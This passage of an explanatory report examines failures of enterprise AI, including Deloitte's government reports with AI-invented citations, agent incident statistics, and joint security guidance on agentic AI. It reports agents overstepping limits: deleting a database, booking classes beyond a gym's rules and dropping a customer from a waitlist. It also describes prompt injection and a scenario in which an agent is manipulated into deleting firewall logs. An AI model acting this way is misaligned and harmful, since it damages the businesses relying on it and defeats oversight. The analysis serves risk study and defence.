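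That position leaves some room for hope, because a company can prevent the harm without solving the underlying problem. Gruss also thinks a lasting solution is possible, but only with a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it. He compares the situation to the software flaws of the 1990s, which he says caused decades of trouble.

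Until such a redesign exists, a company can remove one of Willison's three conditions from each assistant it uses. A team that answers emails from the public could use an assistant that reads them but cannot search internal files. The legal department's assistant could search contracts but not read outside email. Both would be less useful than an assistant that can read everything, and companies mostly bought Copilot for that convenience.

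## Deloitte's report for the Australian government: invented references in professional work

An AI tool that only writes text can still harm a business if that text goes into work other people rely on. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on welfare penalties that cited nonexistent books and articles and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Deloitte's staff had used AI tools to complete the citations. The firm corrected the report and repaid a little over a fifth of its fee.

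### What the department bought and what a reader noticed

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the software matched the law and the department's policies. It delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report on 4 July. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* reports that Deloitte found "system defects" and poor traceability between the framework and the legislation behind it.

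Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, with a book he had never heard of. In Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge says he knew at once that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

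On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department about two books attributed to Crawford, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams and another attributed to Terry Carney. The books did not exist, and apparently neither did the Adams article. Carney had written an article in the journal issue Deloitte cited, but it had a different title.

Five days later the newspaper asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case on robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Deloitte had quoted two sentences and attributed them to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, which has no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this worse than the false books because the report was in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance. He was right, since a department that relies on an invented statement of the law could repeat the kind of mistake the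 review was meant to prevent.

### The AI use that Deloitte left out

The department had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on the department's cloud account. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) revealed that its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's internal AI platform, at the end of the project. The team had used these tools to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case, and to complete and format draft citations from a source list and a style guide.

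Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) objected that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never named AI as the cause. It asked the firm to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte has since refunded the money.

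The corrected report, published on 3 October, disclosed only the code-analysis tool, whose use the department had approved. But in its letter, Deloitte attributed the false citations to the other tools. The partial disclosure seems to have misled people, including Jacobs, who wrote in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the code analysis had produced the false references. Deloitte had marked its letter confidential, and it became public only because the government released it under freedom-of-information law.

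At about the same time, Deloitte agreed to give its nearly 500,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*. The timing is not evidence that the deal and the report's errors were connected, because Deloitte had delivered the report in July and the tools it named in its letter ran on OpenAI's models.

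### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte and the department both say that the corrections leave the findings and recommendations unchanged. That may be true of the findings about software, which drew on the code, internal documents and interviews. The report cited the invented works mostly in passages on law and regulatory theory.

Rudge was not convinced, because Deloitte had replaced some single false references with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. The department's record of its own checks partly supports him. Deloitte proposed replacing the missing Adams article, on choice and responsibility in social security, with a real article by her about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. If the team had read a real source and the AI tool had only garbled its details, Deloitte could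 have restored the original. The Carney reference fits the garbling explanation better, because the author, journal, volume and year were all correct.

### How a model invents a source

A language model writes a citation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It can learn in training that Crawford writes about the rule of law, that Federation Press publishes her, and that legal citations often end with page numbers. Her real book is *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. One of the invented titles, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, is an equally plausible string of words, and a model working from memory can't check whether the book exists.

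A citation can be wrong even when each of its details is likely. If a model gets the author, title, journal, year and page numbers each right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all five right only 59% of the time. Deloitte's team had also asked for complete citations, so leaving a gap would have looked like a failure. That may have made invented details more likely, though Deloitte has not published its prompts.

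Retrieval reduces the problem because a model that first searches a library or the web, as Copilot searches a company's files, can copy a title instead of composing one. But the search may miss the right document, and the model may then make up a plausible title. It may also cite a real work for a claim the work does not support, or cite the wrong place in it. Deloitte's report contained an error of this last kind, attributing a genuine quotation from paragraph 9 of the *Amato* order to paragraph 30. Software can confirm that a work exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

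Even a low error rate matters in a long document. Deloitte's original report listed 141 references. If a model invented references as often as GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in the consumer chats of OpenAI's 2026 study, a list of that length would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one invented reference.

Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) checked the accuracy of each reference in Deloitte's Statement of Assurance and marked 13 of 45 entries for review. They could not find four of the works, and a fifth was one of the invented Crawford books. The rest had faults such as a wrong date, a misnamed author or a citation to an empty section of an Act. This 29% rate is a direct measure of errors in professional work, but it comes from one document already under suspicion, so it is a poor guide to consulting reports in general.

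### Why the reviews missed them

Both organisations had checked the work before publication. Deloitte wrote that its staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors. On 1 July a department official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems in the draft, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The official had evidently checked the footnotes with some care, but the citations to the invented books had no links to test.

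A reviewer has to search for a cited book to discover that it does not exist. Checking 141 references at ten minutes each would take almost 24 hours. Under that week's timetable, the department had one day to comment and Deloitte had one day to deal with edits and formatting.

Polished text probably lowered suspicion too. A citation with exact page numbers used to be fair evidence that somebody had opened the book, because inventing a convincing one took about as much work as copying a real one. With AI tools, inventing one is effortless. This is an inference from the case, not a measured effect, but the department's later check shows how easily a plausible reference passes. Its staff marked one of Carney's articles as accurate in both of Deloitte's documents, although one document cited it to the *Monash University Law Review* and the other to the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. Unless both journals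 published the article, staff looking for errors missed one.

Responsibility was also spread across many people. Those who ran the AI tools may have expected a colleague to check the output, and senior reviewers may have assumed that the team had read its sources. The department had paid for what it called "the highest level of quality assurance", so it had reason to think someone had checked the report. Deloitte has not published who checked what, so this too is an inference. The pattern resembles the silent approvals of AI-written code at companies short of reviewers.

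Deloitte changed its account of how staff had reviewed the AI output. On 2 September it wrote that they had followed their training and the firm's policies. On 14 October Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, apologised and accepted that proper review and oversight processes "were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The later account is more credible because it was against the firm's interest and came after a fuller internal review.

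### Who answers for the work

Deloitte was responsible for the report whichever tools its staff used, and Gorton accepted this. Responsibility within the firm is less clear. According to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, the partner in charge was leaving by December, and the department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. Senator Barbara Pocock objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. Her objection has some merit, since more than one person had handled the work containing the errors.

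Deloitte runs MyAssist in a private cloud to keep prompts and answers confidential, so OpenAI presumably never saw the false citations being written and could have learned little from the episode as it happened. The platform also used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 dates from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI's improvements in later models don't help customers whose staff still use old ones.

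### The Western Australian report of 2026

Deloitte's reports for other governments also came under scrutiny. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on one for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador that cost just under $1.6 million. There was a closer parallel in October 2026, when Western Australia ordered the firm to redo a study on possibly merging three universities. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with finding the errors.

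UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes invented references and totals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. In one scenario, costs of A$514 million and A$145 million were totalled as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. A link to a World Health Organization report contained a tag showing it came from ChatGPT. The wrong totals may be human mistakes, since nothing published ties them to AI.

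| | Federal welfare report, 2025 | Western Australian merger report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | About A$440,000 | A$166,000 |
| Who found the errors | A legal academic, who alerted the media | Members of the public, followed by press reports |
| What gave them away | A book that a specialist knew to be implausible | Clues that needed less expertise, such as wrong sums and a ChatGPT tag |
| AI use stated in the first version | None | Gathering research, summarising and proofreading |
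| Repayment | A$97,587 | Full fee demanded |
| Further action | Inquiry under the supplier code | Three-month suspension from most state work |

In both cases, outsiders found the errors after the client had accepted the report. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* adds that Deloitte had not yet repaid the fee when the state announced the suspension. Officials said the errors did not alter the modelling or the final findings. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thought the scale of the errors undermined confidence in the study and might require a new report or a full manual review.

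### Disclosure, source checks and contract terms

Disclosure did little to help in these cases. Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI, but acknowledged to the department that staff had not followed it. In Western Australia, the firm stated in its report that it had used AI for research, but the false references still reached the client. A disclosure may tell readers where to look for errors, but someone still has to check the references.

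Source checks are more promising, but they can also miss errors. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw an independent review of the federal report before the October correction. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page. The page does not describe these corrections, so they may have been minor.

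The Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025) lists clauses from May 2023 on reporting significant events and a Supplier Code of Conduct from July 2024, both of which predate the errors. Deloitte argued that the errors had no material adverse effect of the kind those clauses cover. By December 2025, Finance had asked every agency that had hired the firm in the past year about the quality of its work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. Finance had recorded no breaches of the code in three reports to the Senate, but those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, so a breach on Deloitte's contract would not have appeared in them.

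There is little evidence yet that any of these measures reduces errors. The Western Australian case came a year after the federal one, which suggests that an apology and a partial refund did not fix the problem across the firm. But a few faulty reports, out of the many Deloitte writes, cannot show whether its error rate has changed.

Cost is not a major obstacle to checking references. At an assumed A$300 an hour, 24 hours of checking would cost about A$7,200, less than 2% of the federal fee. A client could make the final payment depend on a signed list showing who opened each source and what they found.

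## How common these problems are, and what organisations have changed

Like Deloitte's faulty reports, the other cases cannot give a failure rate. Press coverage supplies some of the failures, but nobody counts the attempts.

Counting publicly reported failures is not enough to work out how often companies' AI agents fail. The estimate also depends on what share of failures becomes public and how many tasks the agents attempt. Suppose that 50 failures become public in a year, and that we guess this is one in 20 of all failures. The total would then be about 1,000. If agents attempted ten million tasks that year, they failed once in 10,000 tasks, but if they attempted one million, they failed once in 1,000.

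Companies have reasons to keep that share low. Deloitte's client said the firm had apologised for badly transcribed references without naming AI as the cause. An adviser to companies points out in an Observer opinion article that firms also have no shared definition of an AI incident. If an agent deletes a test database and an engineer restores it within a minute, one company may record an incident and another may not.

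Even the company doesn't notice some failures. Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes an agent on a healthcare platform that the consultancy worked with. A reviewer asked the agent for readmission rates among certain Medicare patients with heart failure. It included patients on the wrong type of plan, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes, and started the count a year too early. The automated evaluation missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the answer looked plausible. A reviewer who knew less about the subject would probably have recorded the answer as a success.

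### What incident databases can show

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. The AI Incident Database also catalogues them, largely from published accounts. Readers can use both to find out whether a kind of failure has happened before and how it happened, but not how likely it is, because the entries depend on what journalists and victims choose to report. Details can also be wrong, as in the OECD's AI-generated summary of the PocketOS deletion.

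A case from Australia shows how much the record of incidents depends on publicity. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. ABC News reported the incident in August 2026, and the national cyber agency then used it as a warning. This one case doesn't show whether similar bookings have gone wrong thousands of times or never. A rise in recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, since it may only mean that companies are using agents more.

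Banks have a better system for their own losses. Since 2002 they have pooled anonymised records through an association called ORX, using common definitions, and Observer reports that the database now holds more than one million events. An AI version would reduce the incentive to hide failures. Calculating a failure rate would still require a count of tasks, which companies could supply from their own logs.

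### What the surveys measured

The broadest recent survey comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) analyse 1,719 responses from May and June. The respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

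Among respondents from companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22%. A company can count as scaling agents even if most of its work involves none. Across all companies, only 12% reported scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering.

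As in 2025, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's operating profit to AI. Wider use has therefore not yet led to profit gains at many more companies, though the question could not detect whether a company's existing gain had grown.

Two other surveys suggest companies mostly give agents easy work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a study of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% of the 603 business and technology leaders in a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks.

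| Survey | Who answered | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels, many of them executives | McKinsey, which sells advice on AI |
| Infosys and HfS, 2026 | 500 global enterprises | A vendor of IT services and a research firm |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato and Amazon Web Services, both vendors |

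These surveys report what managers say about their own organisations. They show how widely companies have adopted agents and how cautious they claim to be, but they do not measure how often agents fail.

### Sinch's 74%

Sinch, which sells infrastructure for communicating with customers, claims in *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) that 74% of organisations have shut down or rolled back a live customer-communications agent because of a governance failure. Sinch and a research institute it does not name surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

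In its press release, Sinch (2026) says that 74% of "enterprises" had withdrawn an agent, but the longer account applies this figure only to those that had put one into use, which were 62% of the organisations surveyed. If the longer account is right, about 46% of all those surveyed had withdrawn an agent. The 74% figure also varies by place, from 63% in North America to 90% in France.

Respondents cited exposure of personal data as the reason for a rollback in 31% of answers, invented information in 22% and problems with auditability in 16%. A company that switches off an agent because it cannot audit it may have acted before any customer was harmed, but it is counted the same way as a company that leaked data.

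Organisations with fully mature guardrails reported rollbacks more often (81%). Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals more failures. This is plausible, and consistent with technical leaders reporting rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% compared with 69%). But companies with mature controls may also have run more agents for longer, or built the controls after something went wrong.

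Sinch has weaker evidence for its proposed remedy, better communications infrastructure, which it sells. It calls satisfaction with that infrastructure the best predictor of successful deployment, but bases this on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction and respondents' confidence in their deployments. Sinch itself says that confidence is not associated with fewer failures, so the correlation is weak evidence that better infrastructure would prevent a rollback.

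### Did trust in agents fall within a month?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about how they test agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they allowed some production changes without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

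The 56% includes the 24% of organisations that were still working towards allowing unreviewed changes. Only 32% already allowed them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

The two months' results are only loosely comparable because VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups. A larger share of August's respondents had the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44%. This probably does not explain the fall, since these decision-makers were more permissive than respondents overall in both months and should have raised August's figure. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

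Another result suggests that the groups differed in ways VentureBeat did not adjust for. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so the August group probably included more OpenAI customers than the earlier one.

VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), covered 157 enterprises, about two-thirds of which allowed or planned unreviewed changes. July's figure may have been unusually high. August's 56% comes from about 118 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Chance alone could produce a drop roughly as large as the one from June to August. The surveys are fair evidence that many VentureBeat readers want a person to approve production changes, but they don't reliably show that companies lost trust in agents over the summer.

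In the August survey, 61% of organisations that tested AI before deployment said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is the share of companies with at least one failure, so it can be high even when few releases fail. If each release has a 5% chance of such a failure, a company that makes 20 releases has a 64% chance of at least one. The finding shows that passing internal tests doesn't guarantee that a release will avoid such failures, but it would be much more informative if VentureBeat had also asked how many releases each company made.

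### Agents in real use

Studies of teams with working agents are more useful than surveys of executives' trust. *Measuring Agents in Production*, led by the researcher Melissa Pan, surveyed more than 300 such teams and found that reliability was their main difficulty, because it was hard to ensure and check that an agent's work was correct. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises the results.

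Teams dealt with this mostly by limiting what their agents did. Of the agents studied, 68% carried out fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Most used ready-made models with prompts written and adjusted by hand. The study is good evidence of what working agents were like in 2025, when long-running models were less capable. It deliberately excluded projects that companies had abandoned, so it cannot be used to estimate the share that fail.

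It also helps explain why dramatic failures such as the PocketOS deletion may be unusual. An agent that stops to check with a person after a few steps has little time to search a company's files for a password. Companies lose some of this protection as they allow longer tasks.

The study of a software company by He and colleagues counted both changes and reversals, unlike most of this evidence, and found that the share of changes developers reversed did not rise. Laboratory evidence is less reassuring. Cognizant's *Beyond the agent harness* (2026) cites a Princeton team that measured 14 models released over 18 months and found that, on one customer-service test, reliability improved at one-seventh the rate of accuracy. Cognizant sells services meant to make agents reliable, but the Princeton team made the measurements.

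### The five risks in the May 2026 guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the security risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

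| Risk | How it arises | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The system around the agent is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, so an intruder can keep using them |
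| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way, or someone manipulates it | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider slips the request into a routine instruction |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread one another's errors | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system strains, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the scattered logs do not show which one erred |

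The purchasing scenario is a "confused deputy" attack. The attacker isn't authorised to approve payments but the agent is, so the attacker gets the agent to approve one. The payment then appears in the logs under the agent's name and looks legitimate. Giving agents only the permissions they need (least privilege) limits what the attacker can gain, and separate credentials for each agent make the misuse easier to trace.

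The categories overlap. In the log-deletion scenario, the agent misbehaves because someone manipulated it, but it could delete the logs only because it had excessive write access. The structural category adds most to ordinary security advice, because agents may each work acceptably alone and fail only when they exchange work.

The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they advise against letting agents write to their own logs. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since a company could simplify or drop the process instead. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring and a way to halt agents.

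This is sound advice, but "low-risk" is open to interpretation. Engineers might consider a change to a billing tool low-risk because it involves no customer data, as Amazon's engineers may have done before the December outage. The agencies recommend classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, which is a better test than how important the system seems.

### Widening access by a rule set in advance

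The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access as it proves reliable and less when it fails. A company might start with an agent that only reads data, then let it propose changes for a person to make, then let it make reversible changes itself. The agencies do not say how many failures should stop the process. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing release decisions on measures such as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how often attacks on it succeed.

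Suppose a company will let an agent make changes on its own only if it first proposes 3,000 changes that all stay within its permissions. By the $3/p$ rule, an agent that exceeds its permissions once in 1,000 changes has only a 5% chance of passing. One that does so once in 10,000 has a 74% chance, so the test would also reject about a quarter of such agents. A longer test would catch more bad agents but also reject more good ones. Which error matters more depends on whether the company can undo the changes.

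The company has to choose the rule before it sees the results. If it reruns the test after each failure without fixing anything, the worse agent will more likely than not have passed by the 14th attempt. OpenAI faced a similar temptation with the flattering GPT-4o update, which it released after giving good usage figures more weight than testers' doubts. The company should also restart the count for each new model version, since the old results describe a different model.

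Rules like this require a company to spend money on tests. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, claims that companies that focused on evaluation put nearly six times as many AI projects into production, according to ITPro's *Want to deliver a successful agentic AI project?* The tests may have helped, but companies also tend to write tests for projects they already intend to launch.

### Auditors, contracts and insurers

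Customers cannot inspect everything a supplier does, so some now look to outside auditors. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and other companies helped to develop. Independent auditors check whether an agent meets it, and insurers have begun to write policies based on it. Observer also describes PACT AI, a group launched in summer 2026 to promote independent verification. Its members include Mount Sinai Health System and the National Retail Federation.

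The article gives no evidence yet that audited agents fail less often. An audit also describes an agent at one time, with one set of permissions. If a customer connects a certified agent to its payment system, the auditor may never have examined that setup, so the customer still has to check it.

The Observer article proposes contract terms that large buyers could demand together, within the limits of competition law:

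- independent test results for the use the buyer has in mind
- access to evidence after an incident
- repairs when an agreed control fails
- a right to suspend the agent while the supplier makes them.

The second term would have helped PocketOS, which waited more than 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. Small firms can rarely negotiate such terms, but they would benefit if suppliers adopted them for all customers. Evidence would also be easier to obtain if customers held the records, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

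Insurers could make some of these conditions hard to ignore, as cyber insurers did when they made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a condition of cover. AI risk is harder to price. If a $5 million loss has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year, the annual premium must be at least $50,000 to cover it, but if the chance is one in 1,000, the minimum is only $5,000. An insurer that cannot tell which chance is right may charge too much or exclude the risk. In time, insurers could also help measure the risk, because they know both how many policies they have sold and how many claims they have paid.

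### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU has postponed the AI Act's heaviest duties, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for listed uses had been due to start in August 2026.

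The duties apply to organisations that use a high-risk system as well as to its maker. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank finds a serious incident, it must inform the maker and the authorities. Those reports could eventually document some of the missing failures, but again they would not include the number of decisions the systems made.

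The high-risk rules would probably not cover most of the business failures in the earlier cases. The list of high-risk uses does not include a coding agent that maintains a car-rental database or a chatbot that formats a consultant's footnotes. Those companies still have obligations to their customers under contract and ordinary law.

### Waiting has costs too

There is good evidence that serious failures happen and get past internal tests, and the agencies judge that security practices are still immature. Both are reasons to adopt agents slowly. The flat profit figures suggest that many companies would lose little by waiting. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* reports a poll by the research firm Gartner in which 31% of respondents planned to wait for the technology to develop before investing further. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst,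 told Business Standard that most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now.

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. People are poor judges of this, so the 30% rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues measured is stronger evidence. McKinsey classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of profits to AI. These respondents were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions. This is weak evidence that agents cause success, because the group has only 92 members and McKinsey selected them for saying that AI had raised their profits.

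A company that postpones deploying an agent also keeps the human errors and backlogs of its current process. In security, attackers will use capable models whether or not defenders do. None of the surveys compares an agent's failures with those of people doing the same work, which is the comparison a company most needs.

A company can make that comparison itself at modest cost. It can give an agent and its staff the same sample of past tasks, have someone mark the results without knowing who produced them, and count the errors on each side. A lower error rate may be enough reason to start using the agent for work the company can undo. The average error rate is not enough to judge irreversible work, because one rare mistake by a fast agent could do more harm than years of small human mistakes.
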